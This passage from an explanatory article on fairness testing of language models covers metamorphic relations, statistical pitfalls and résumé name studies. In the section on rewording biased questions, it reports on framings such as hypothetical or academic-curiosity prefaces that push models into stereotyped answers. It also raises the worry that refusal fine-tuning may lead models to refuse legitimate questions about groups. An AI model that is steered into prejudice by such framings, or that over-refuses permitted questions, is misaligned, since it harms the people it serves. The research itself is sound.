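The judge did better when the answers were easier to compare. When the prompt asked for a ranked list, such as the top five skills for a television presenter, GPT-4 found all 12 biased cases, although its average precision fell to 70%. Asking the judge a narrower question also helps. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to decide, for example, whether an answer named one of two groups as lazier. Its decisions matched a human check for 96.7% of a sample of 420 answers.

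Even a 3.3% error rate can affect a comparison, because it means about 13 wrong labels in 385 answers, which is as large as some of the differences between versions of a prompt. If the judge makes more mistakes about one group than another, its errors can also create a difference between the groups that is not in the tested model's answers.

### Two runs of the same prompt

Suppose a model advises a bank on loans and says yes 90% of the time, whoever the applicant is. A tester runs the prompt once for a man and once for a woman. The answers differ if he gets a yes and she gets a no, or the reverse, which has a probability of

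0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

In 1,000 pairs, the tester will find about 180 violations, although the model ignores sex completely. The invariance relation f(u, a) = f(u, a′) is the wrong requirement for a program like this. A better one is that each answer should be equally likely for both groups:

P(f(u, a) = y) = P(f(u, a′) = y) for every answer y.

No single pair of answers can violate this version, so the tester has to estimate probabilities.

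The simplest remedy is to run each prompt several times and keep the majority answer. With three runs, this model's majority answer is "no" only 2.8% of the time, and the 180 false violations fall to about 54. With five runs, they fall to about 17. However, a majority vote can hide real differences. If the model says "yes" in 90% of runs for each man and 70% of runs for each woman, the majority answer over enough runs will be "yes" for nearly everybody, and the 20-point gap disappears.

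Recording the share of yes answers keeps that information but takes many runs. With 20 runs for each version of one prompt, the estimated difference in that share between the man and the woman has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Testers will usually learn more about a model's general behaviour by spreading their runs over many prompts.

Another remedy is a same-prompt baseline, for which the tester runs each version twice and counts how often the model disagrees with itself. Let p be the probability of a yes for the man and q for the woman. The violation rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the average rate of self-disagreement is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other leaves

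(p − q)².

The excess over the baseline is therefore zero when the model treats the two alike, but tiny even when the difference is moderate. If the model outputs "yes" for 90% of men and 80% of women, 1,000 pairs will contain about 260 violations, against a baseline of 250. Chance shifts the violation count by about 14 in either direction, so the tester would probably miss this 10-point gap.

The tester also needs the baseline for both versions. In this example, two runs for the man differ 18% of the time and two runs for the woman 32%. A tester who measured only the woman's baseline would find fewer violations than expected.

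### Testing the direction

A test named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar makes much better use of the same 1,000 pairs. It ignores the pairs with matching answers and asks whether the others lean in one direction. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man gets a yes, and c the number in which only the woman does. If neither is favoured overall, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

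(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For the model that says yes to 90% of both groups, b and c are both around 90 and the statistic is near zero. For the model with the gap of 10 points, b is about 180 and c about 80, so the statistic is 10,000/260, or about 38. That is overwhelming evidence of a difference that the baseline comparison would probably have missed.

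McNemar's test has the opposite weakness to the baseline comparison, because effects in different directions can cancel. If a model favours men who want to open a garage and women who want to open a nursery, b may equal c. The baseline comparison avoids this by squaring the differences. A careful tester would do both, and would run McNemar's test separately for each kind of prompt. The pairs should also come from different prompts, because 50 runs of one prompt provide much less information than 50 prompts. If only a few pairs disagree, the tester should calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses.

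Splitting the data also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 20 relations at the 5% level and the model treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the level by the number of tests, which here means testing each relation at the 0.25% level. This makes real effects harder to find, which is a good reason to choose a few important comparisons in advance.

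### Why deterministic decoding settles less than it seems to

Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word and so give the same answer to the same prompt. But Zheng and colleagues point out that answers can vary even at zero because of the hardware and software that run the model.

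Even perfectly repeatable answers can be misleading, because deterministic decoding shows only the most likely answer. It exaggerates small differences near the 50% mark and hides large ones elsewhere. Suppose a model's first word is "yes" with a probability of 51% for a man and 49% for a woman. At zero temperature, he always gets a yes and she always gets a no, although users at ordinary settings would see a gap of only 2 points. If the probabilities are 95% and 55%, both always get a yes, and the test misses a gap of 40 points.

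It also makes the same-prompt baseline useless, because the model gives the same answer every time. The answer may still change when the tester adds a comma or moves a clause. The tester then has to measure the baseline using changes that keep the group the same, such as rephrasing the question or replacing one woman's name with another's.

### How often a violation is a false alarm

The best evidence on false alarms comes from ordinary language tasks. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They applied 36 relations, such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms, to four tasks, including answering questions and labelling sentiment. On average, 18% of the tests failed.

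Three people then checked 967 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The sample included up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so it gives rare kinds of violation as much weight as common ones.

Faulty follow-up inputs were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question about Chile's capital hard to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms were pairs in which both answers said, in different words, that the answer was unknown.

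Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in half of them or fewer. A single run is therefore poor evidence about any one pair. Consistent failure did not show that a violation was genuine either. Of the violations that the reviewers considered real, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 23% of the false alarms. The figure was 46% when the follow-up input was faulty, because a question that has lost its meaning is still meaningless when it is asked again.

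Cho and colleagues left out studies that dealt only with fairness, so 38% is not an estimate for fairness tests, where the true figure could well be higher. A model that answers a rephrased question inconsistently has a fault whatever the cause, but the inconsistency is evidence of discrimination only if it depends on the group.

### Tests that change the person

The fairness studies below used models released between 2023 and spring 2025, so the exact failure rates are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026. The measurement problems still apply to any model that generates its words by random sampling.

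Reddy and colleagues made 4,700 prompts from 12 templates, with two to four attributes in each, such as religion, occupation and marital status. They tested GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 with 17 relations. Some relations add, remove or replace attributes. Others only reorder or rephrase the prompt, for example by moving John's age to after the statement that he is an African American software engineer.

Because these rewordings leave the group unchanged, they can serve as a rough baseline, although Reddy and colleagues count the resulting differences as fairness faults too. On LLaMA 3, a relation that only reordered the details about a person produced the most tone violations. On GPT-4, removing every attribute produced about 2,200 tone violations, but three relations that only rephrased the prompt and two that replaced attributes each produced around 2,000. Most of these changes in tone therefore seem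 to come from the wording or from chance. The group may still have some effect, since Reddy and colleagues say some of the smallest reorderings led to fewer violations.

Many of the prompts are worded as if the model were the person described, which makes the results harder to interpret. When asked in one prompt whether being a Hispanic, widowed lawyer had changed its perspective on life, GPT-4 replied with general remarks about such a person's experiences. When "artist" replaced "lawyer" in the prompt, GPT-4 replied that it was an AI and had no personal experiences. Both replies are reasonable, and another run might have reversed them.

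*GenFair* uses the same list of attributes but varies the prompts more. It starts with 15 templates, then swaps attributes, intensifies them ("financial hardship" becomes "severe financial hardship") and moves them to extremes such as very young or very old. This produced 37,000 source prompts, and the experiment used the first 7,000. The table shows the share of pairs with a different tone.

| Source of the prompts | GPT-4 | LLaMA 3 |
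|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 73% | 69% |
| Fixed templates | 54% | 51% |
| A grammar modelled on ASTRAEA | 39% | 36% |

The paper treats the higher rates as better fault detection, but they could also mean more false alarms. One of GenFair's relations changes a male nurse who is recognised for his patient care into a female nurse who is not recognised for hers. A sympathetic reply to the second sentence would count as a fairness fault. The comparison with ASTRAEA is also doubtful because the new version of its grammar produced very unnatural sentences. Their average perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 6,722, compared with 291 for GenFair's.

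Both papers also give the temperature as 0.7, which makes answers vary, but describe the decoding as deterministic. Each prompt got only one answer, so readers cannot tell how many of the violations would have appeared without any change to the prompt.

### CAFFE and the 60% improvement

CAFFE begins with CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 pairs of sentences that apply a stereotype to two groups. It reduces each pair to a topic and two groups, for example emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. The tester chooses the purpose of the prompt, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation, and GPT-4o mini writes matching prompts about the two groups. Parziale and colleagues generated twelve pairs for each topic and purpose because further prompts added little new vocabulary.

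They report that CAFFE improves the detection of fairness violations by up to 60% compared with earlier metamorphic testing. This figure compares CAFFE's failure rates for LLaMA 2 with the ones published for METAL:

| Task | METAL | CAFFE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | about 32% | 93.8% |
| Sentiment analysis | about 68% | 99.0% |
| Question answering | about 92% | 91.8% |

On toxicity detection, CAFFE's rate is about 62 percentage points higher than METAL's, or nearly three times as high. Parziale and colleagues did not rerun METAL, so the two tools used different prompts and compared answers differently. Even a fair model could hardly pass a similarity threshold that fails 99% of pairs. CAFFE also collected only one answer per prompt from each model and had no same-prompt baseline, so some of the failures may be ordinary variation.

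Some of its paired prompts should also get different answers. In one pair, one prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the other is about how it affects the lives of straight men. A well-informed answer about gay men might discuss homophobia in a way that would make little sense for straight men. The invariance relation is much easier to defend for a question about how to write a business plan, where the group is irrelevant.

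Romero-Arjona and colleagues chose prompts closer to that kind and had human reviewers judge the answers. They ran 90 tests on each of three small models (Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral), covering gender, sexual orientation and religion. The reviewers found bias in 28 tests for Llama 3 (31%), 40 for Gemma (44%) and 46 for Mistral (51%). When asked for best practices for a Jewish software developer, Gemma suggested integrating the principles of the Torah. Mistral advised Alex to delegate tasks at work, and Alexa to delegate them at work and at home.

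They also designed relations that reduce randomness by asking for a yes or no. For example, the model first lists the qualities of a good software developer, and the tester then asks whether the same list would suit a bisexual software developer. The answer should be yes. These relations revealed no bias in early trials, so the team dropped them. The reviewers did find some biased cases when the order was reversed, such as when the model first answered a question about a bisexual chef and then had to say whether its answer also suited chefs in general. Each test ran only once, so the difference between Alex and Alexa could still be due to chance.

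### When the model looks things up

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to each prompt and adds them to what the language model reads. A mention of someone's race can then affect the answer both by influencing the model directly and by changing which passages the search finds.

Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for organisations to run on modest computers. The document collection consisted of online comments, about 8% of them toxic. They added 21 descriptions of a person's race, gender, sexual orientation or age to texts and checked whether the model's sentiment label changed. The additions violated up to a third of the metamorphic relations, and racial descriptions were the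 main cause.

Oliveira and colleagues define a Retriever Robustness Score to examine the search separately. The score is the average distance between the vectors of the passages found with and without the description, plus the share of passages whose label changes between toxic and non-toxic. A score of 0 means that the description made no difference. If the average distance is 0.3 and two of five passages change label, the score is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The search usually returns the same passages for the same text, so the score avoids most of the randomness in the model's answers.

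The strict form of Oliveira and colleagues' relation requires all the labels for a text to match, which is hard for a program with random output to satisfy. If a model gives its usual label 99% of the time, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of 22 runs (the original and 21 variations) will give a different one. They therefore also measure the share of variations that change the label, which doesn't grow just because a tester tries more variations.

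### Rewording a biased question

BiasAsker, a 2023 tool by Yuxuan Wan and colleagues, tests models with questions that directly invite prejudice, such as who is lazier, men or women. A model may refuse to answer only because it has learned to recognise such questions. Salimian and colleagues therefore rewrote 385 of BiasAsker's 8,978 questions using six metamorphic relations. Four add a sentence before the question: a remark that it is hypothetical, an appeal to academic curiosity, an instruction to assume that both groups are in identical circumstances, or a related sentence from a large collection. The fifth replaces the attribute with its negated opposite ("are dishonest" becomes "are not honest"), and the sixth swaps the order of the groups.

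These relations don't change anyone's protected attribute. They test whether a model that gives an unbiased answer to one version of a question also does so for the other versions. Salimian and colleagues ran each prompt three times and took the majority label. An answer counted as biased if it chose a group, agreed with the stereotype or tried to explain it. The table shows the percentage of unbiased answers for the original questions and four of the relations.

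| Model | Original | Identical circumstances | Related sentence | Attribute reversed | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 79.5 | 68.1 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.4 | 60.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 54.0 | 33.8 | 52.7 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 56.4 | 50.4 | 46.0 | 59.7 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 21.0 | 33.5 |

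In the later journal version, Salimian and colleagues cover seven models and report drops of up to 27 percentage points. The related sentence usually had the largest effect, even though it was supposed to be neutral. In one case, GPT-4o mini refused to choose when asked the question about laziness, but it chose men when the sentence "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded" came before the question.

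Swapping the groups appears to have little effect on the percentage of biased answers, but that percentage doesn't show which group the model chose. A model that always chose the first group would give a biased answer to both versions, so its score would not change, even though it had no preference between the groups. To distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for one group, a tester would have to record which group the model chose each time. Some questions also have factual answers, such as whether White people or Pacific Islanders are poorer, so naming a group is not always a sign of prejudice.

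The preprint's significance tests treat the versions as if each had used a separate set of 385 questions, when all used the same set. This usually makes a real difference harder to detect. For example, the instruction to assume identical circumstances reduced DeepSeek's unbiased answers from 217 to 194, with a reported p-value of 0.11. Under McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, this difference would be significant at the 5% level if fewer than 138 of the 385 questions changed label in either direction. The preprint does not report how many did.

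The main finding still holds after correction for multiple comparisons. The full table has 36 comparisons with the original questions, so about two should be significant at the 5% level by chance, but 14 were. About seven would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. One of the 14 was an improvement, in which an appeal to academic curiosity raised GPT-4o mini's share of unbiased answers from 49.1% to 56.9%.

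Salimian and colleagues also used the rewritten questions to fine-tune models. They took another 385 questions, each with six variations, paired every version with a short refusal such as "I can't answer that", and added an equal number of ordinary questions with correct answers. In the journal version, three models gave safe answers between 87.6% and 88.9% of the time after fine-tuning, up from as little as 54.7%. Putting seven examples in the prompt instead was unreliable. In the preprint, it raised DeepSeek's share of safe answers from 54.9% to 61.0% but lowered LLaMA 3.1's from 54.7% to 40.8%.

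The test questions used the same templates and the same six relations as the training questions, so the models may mainly have learned to refuse questions of this form. Their accuracy on general-knowledge questions, such as what the pH of pure water is, fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance. But those questions don't test whether the models now also refuse legitimate questions about groups, such as why women live longer than men on average.

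## Names as signals of race and gender in résumé tests

Employers who screen applicants with a language model give it résumés, which in the United States normally state neither race nor sex. A tester therefore has no race or sex field to change and usually changes the applicant's name instead. Social scientists tested human employers this way long before language models existed, and they call the method a correspondence study.

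### Emily and Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random carried a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, so white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names considerably more than those with Black-sounding names.

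In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger study of about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

An employer who receives the same résumé twice under different names will notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. Their result is therefore an average, and it can't show that any particular employer rejected Lakisha because of her name. A language model doesn't remember earlier applicants if each one arrives in a new conversation. A tester can therefore submit the identical résumé twice, which turns the correspondence study into a metamorphic test:

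1. Choose a job advertisement and a résumé, and keep both fixed.
2. Choose a list of names for each group. To test for racial bias, compare names of the same sex.
3. Run the model on the résumé with a name from one list, then in a separate request with a name from the other.
4. Compare the two scores or interview decisions. A changed decision violates the invariance relation.
5. Repeat this for many jobs, résumés and names, and average the differences, keeping track of which group each one favours.

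Step 5 is still necessary because a name says more about a person than race or sex.

### What else a name says

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), S. Michael Gaddis asked people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to recognise a name as Black if it was popular with less educated Black mothers, like DaShawn and Tanisha, than if it was popular with highly educated Black mothers, like Jalen and Nia. A tester who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer family. Names can also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion, and some are less familiar to the reader than others.

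Bertrand and Mullainathan had anticipated the objection about class. Within each race, they found no consistent link between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who typically chose it. But they had only nine names for each combination of race and sex, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Callback rates varied a lot between individual names. Employers called back 9.6% of the applicants named Ebony, 7.9% of those named Emily and 2.2% of those named Aisha, although some of this variation is chance, since each name appeared on only about 200 résumés.

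A simple model shows which of these problems go away with more names. Suppose that the score for résumé r with name n is

f(r, n) = q(r) + g(n) + s(n) + t(n) + e(n),

where q is the effect of the résumé itself, g the effect of the group that the name signals, s the effect of the social class it suggests, t the effect of how familiar it is, and e any quirk of that particular name. When the tester uses the same résumés for groups A and B, q cancels out. With many names in each group, the quirks average out too. The remaining difference between the groups' average scores is

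(g_A − g_B) + (s_A − s_B) + (t_A − t_B),

where each term is now an average over the group's names. Class and familiarity cancel only if the two lists are alike in these respects, however long the lists are. For example, suppose a model ignores race but takes off 4 points for names it associates with poor families. If 70% of the Black names and 20% of the white names on the lists have this association, Black applicants will score 4 × 0.5 = 2 points lower on average.

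Familiarity may matter even more for a language model than for a human reader, because rare names appear less often in its training data. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, addressed this by considering frequency when they chose their 120 names. A tester can similarly use birth records to match the lists of names on parents' education.

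Whether class is a confound depends on the question. A real applicant called Lakisha loses the interview whether the model scores her lower because it associates her name with being Black or with being poor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably say that such associations are part of what race means in America. The distinction matters more for predicting what happens to other applicants. If class explains the gap, the model may not penalize a Black applicant called Emily, but it may penalize a white applicant whose name suggests poverty.

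### Results that point in opposite directions

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn text into vectors. They ranked résumés by how close their vectors were to a job description's vector, and checked which group's names did better. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

Like AequeVox's counts of violations, these percentages don't show how large the advantage was, and they are easy to misread. The Science News Explores article *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reported that the models preferred male names nearly 90% of the time, but some of the 88.9% of tests that didn't favor female names showed no significant difference between the sexes. Black men had the worst results.

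Studies of chat models have mostly found the opposite bias. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, found that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. In *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. A plausible explanation, which Gaebler and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that training chat models to avoid prejudiced answers overcorrects. The bias against men may not affect all groups of men equally, so VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) recommends testing combinations of race and gender.

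Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they made four pairs of profiles, identical except that one profile in each pair had a Black name and the other a white name. Each model, set to zero temperature, answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A similar test for gender used 48,048 pairs. The table shows the gaps for five of the models in percentage points, where a positive gap favours white or male names.

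| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white or male names. Gao and colleagues write that its race gap exceeds the 1.6 points in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, but the main figure in that experiment was 2.1, so the model discriminated about as much as the employers did. The other models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black and female names. The largest gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, for Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.80 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The newer models' results are good evidence that the old bias is not universal,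 but a single model is weak evidence for a claim about the whole 2023 generation.

The gaps understate how many decisions names affect. For GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the name changed the decision in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. The model favoured the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. For Llama-3.1-8B, 3,643 decisions changed, or 15.2%. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it favoured the Black name about 2,183 times and the white name about 1,460 times, so most of the decisions favouring a Black name were offset by decisions favouring a white one. Because the temperature was zero, ordinary variation between runs can't explain most of these changes. The model more likely reacts to individual names, as the sentiment models did with 30 male and 30 female names.

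This also makes the smaller gaps less certain than their confidence intervals imply. Gao and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the job advertisements, which accounts for the choice of jobs but not the choice of names. Suppose there are 20 names in each group, and their individual effects on the callback rate have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the groups' averages then has a standard error of

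√(2²/20 + 2²/20) = 0.63 points,

no matter how many advertisements the tester uses. Gaps of 0.4 to 0.7 points, such as those for Gemini-2.5-flash and Gemma-4-31B, could then come from the particular names on the lists. A better calculation would resample the names as well.

The result can also depend on whether the model compares résumés or rates them separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) showed models two résumés at once, one with a male name and one with a female name, and asked them to choose. They chose the candidate with the female name more often. When the models rated each résumé by itself, the ratings were much closer to parity. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a large gap, because a model might give both candidates 8 out of 10 but still pick the woman every time it has to choose between them.

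### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Most of these tests give the model a short, generic instruction, whereas a company would describe the job, the firm and how selective it wants to be. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate removes the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and limits such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates of up to 12% then appeared in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All significant differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

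The limit on how many to accept could have this effect even if the model's scores stay the same. Suppose a model gives applicants scores evenly distributed from 60 to 90, then adds 1 point for women. If it invites everyone above 50, all the applicants get an interview and the test finds no violations. If it invites only those above 87, it accepts 10% of men and 13.3% of women. As with the loan applicants who worked 38 to 42 hours, the protected attribute changes the decision only near the boundary, and a selective employer's boundary falls within the range of applicants' scores. The limit doesn't explain an effect of the company description, which may change how the model weighs the candidates.

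The models also reacted to subtler signals than names, such as a candidate's college. Their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so an auditor reading it would miss the problem. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they identified the directions in the models' internal vectors that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This usually reduced the differences to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%.

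Their findings make it risky to declare a model fair based on a simple prompt. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, showed no significant gap in the test by Gao and colleagues, but the prompt in that test named the firm and the job without describing the firm's culture or limiting the number of interviews.

### Opposite gaps in 98 occupations

*Automating Inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, examined how language models write and screen résumés. Elass, an economist at Bocconi University, had registered the plan for the experiments two and a half years earlier (Elass 2024). The published version covered 98 American occupations and six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 résumés, 60 for each combination of model and occupation, and the researchers varied only the applicant's gender. They then had models score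 the résumés and recommend salaries.

On average, men and women received nearly the same scores. However, female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, according to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. They scored higher than men by about the same amount in occupations where more than 80% of workers are women. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks this pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It probably explains part of the conflict, since a study's average depends on which jobs it includes, but it can't explain the race results or why different models gave different answers about the same jobs.

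Human employers show a similar pattern. Kline, Rose and Walters found no significant gender gap on average, but the gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If these gaps are normally distributed around zero, nearly half of the companies favour one sex by more than 2 points.

A 2.7% difference in average scores can have a larger effect when there is a cutoff. Suppose men's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 15, and women's average 2.7% less, or 77.8. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 85, about 37% of the men and 32% of the women will pass. The researchers' simulation gave a similar result for the occupations with the fewest women, where female applicants were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through the first screening. None of this involved real vacancies, so it doesn't show how many women have lost interviews.

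Testing each occupation separately, as the researchers recommend, takes a lot of data. If 30 of the 60 résumés that a model wrote for an occupation are for women, and the scores have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between the sexes has a standard error of about 3.9 points, which is larger than the effect. With 98 tests at the 5% level, about five would give false alarms by chance. Grouping occupations by their share of women avoids both problems, provided the tester chooses the groups in advance. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed only the gender in more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs and also found that the effect depends on the occupation.

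### Gender in the wording

A name test keeps the rest of the résumé fixed, so it can't detect bias introduced while writing it. In the PNAS study, the models more often described women as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely earn a promotion. Stanford University (2025) describes a related study in *Nature*, in which ChatGPT presented women as younger and less experienced than men from the same information.

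Removing the name does not remove these differences. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess whether a model had written the résumé for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing if the sexes were equally common. A classifier might do better or worse on résumés written by people rather than these models. Human employers may also notice differences in wording. According to *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, earlier research found that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. A less feminine style may therefore not protect women from discrimination.

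The screening models in the PNAS study reacted both to the wording and to the stated gender. These invented scores for a job in a male-dominated occupation show how the two effects add up:

| | Stated to be a man | Stated to be a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 78.8 | 77.8 |

Changing the stated gender from male to female on either résumé lowers the score by 1 point, and the usual test would find only this difference. A woman who asks a model to write her résumé loses another 1.2 points because of the wording, so she ends up 2.2 points, or about 2.7%, behind a man with the same background. The choice between these comparisons resembles the choice between the invariance relation and counterfactual fairness. Here, though, a tester can measure how gender affects the text by running the writing model twice, once for each gender,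 without guessing how the applicant's life would have differed.

Giving the writing models more detail about a person's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, about seven times the gap it was meant to correct, and did so in every kind of occupation.

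In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, the same team (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that the models they had tested by then discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated occupations. The later published average of nearly zero may reflect newer models, a different mix of occupations, or both.

### Stating the gender or only implying it

A tester can write "the candidate is a woman" or put "Emily" at the top of the résumé, and the two can give different results. One reason is that names are less certain signals. Suppose a model takes 95% of applicants with female names for women, and 5% of those with male names. If it reacts only to the gender it infers, then

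gap with names = (0.95 − 0.05) × gap with stated gender,

or 90% of the gap it would show if it knew everyone's gender. For a list with many names like Jordan or Taylor, the gap would shrink much further. This can make an effect smaller, but it can't reverse it unless the model gets most of the names wrong.

In the PNAS study, when gender was stated outright, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. Antipov reports that when names indicated gender instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 switched to recommending more.

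Nobody has established why. The names may have carried associations with class or age that the plain statement lacks. A model may also treat an explicit statement as something the user wants considered, since the user would otherwise have little reason to mention it, and so adjust its advice to what women typically earn. A name doesn't support that inference because every résumé has one.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested both stated gender and names as signals in questions about what salary to ask for. In 6,000 queries that stated the gender, recommendations for men averaged $2,408 higher (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720), and they were higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. In 20,000 queries per model that used names alone, recommendations were again higher for men overall, but the size of the difference varied by model.

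For a tool that screens résumés, changing the name is a more relevant test than changing a stated gender, because real applications contain names and rarely state gender. A chatbot that gives salary advice needs both tests, because some users mention that they are women and others only paste in a résumé.

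## What a failed test and a passed test show about bias

A violation shows that a model gave different outputs for two related inputs. To conclude that the model is biased against real people, a tester has to accept five further claims:

1. Only the protected attribute changed.
2. The output ought not to depend on it.
3. The difference is not noise.
4. Such inputs occur in use.
5. The difference harms someone.

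Earlier findings give reasons to doubt some failed tests. Of the 47 violations that the strict test reported among the FairLay-ML cases, 10 disappeared once the researchers adjusted related features such as "husband". When Cho and colleagues reran failed language-model tests, only 28% failed in all ten runs. Some search tools have also produced unrealistic inputs, such as ten-year-old borrowers. Testers can reduce these problems by editing more carefully, repeating runs and using realistic inputs. But testing cannot show whether the output ought to depend on the attribute, or whether a difference does harm.

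The conclusion depends on all five claims, so small doubts add up. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

### When an attribute should matter

Age is a protected attribute in hiring, but an intensive care doctor who ignored a patient's age would be making a mistake. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 metamorphic relations for models that predict whether intensive care patients will die, deteriorate or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one of them, the tester raises a patient's age by ten years and expects the predicted risk of death not to fall:

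f(x′) ≥ f(x) − 0.01,

where 0.01 is a small tolerance. In another, the tester changes the patient's race or ethnicity and expects the predicted risk of sepsis to stay within 0.05 of the original.

For the age relation, Wu and colleagues cite APACHE II, a standard scale for how ill a patient is. For the race relation, they cite a review of ethics in medical machine learning. They plan to check the direction of each relation against hospital records and have two or three intensive care doctors review the list, but they have not yet done either.

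Records can confirm that older patients die more often, but not that a model should ignore race. If they showed more sepsis among Black patients, a model might predict sepsis more accurately by using race, and somebody would still have to decide whether to allow that. One argument for allowing it is that a model that underestimates a patient's risk may delay their treatment. An argument against is that the difference may come from poorer care before admission, in which case race would be a crude substitute for things the hospital could measure directly.

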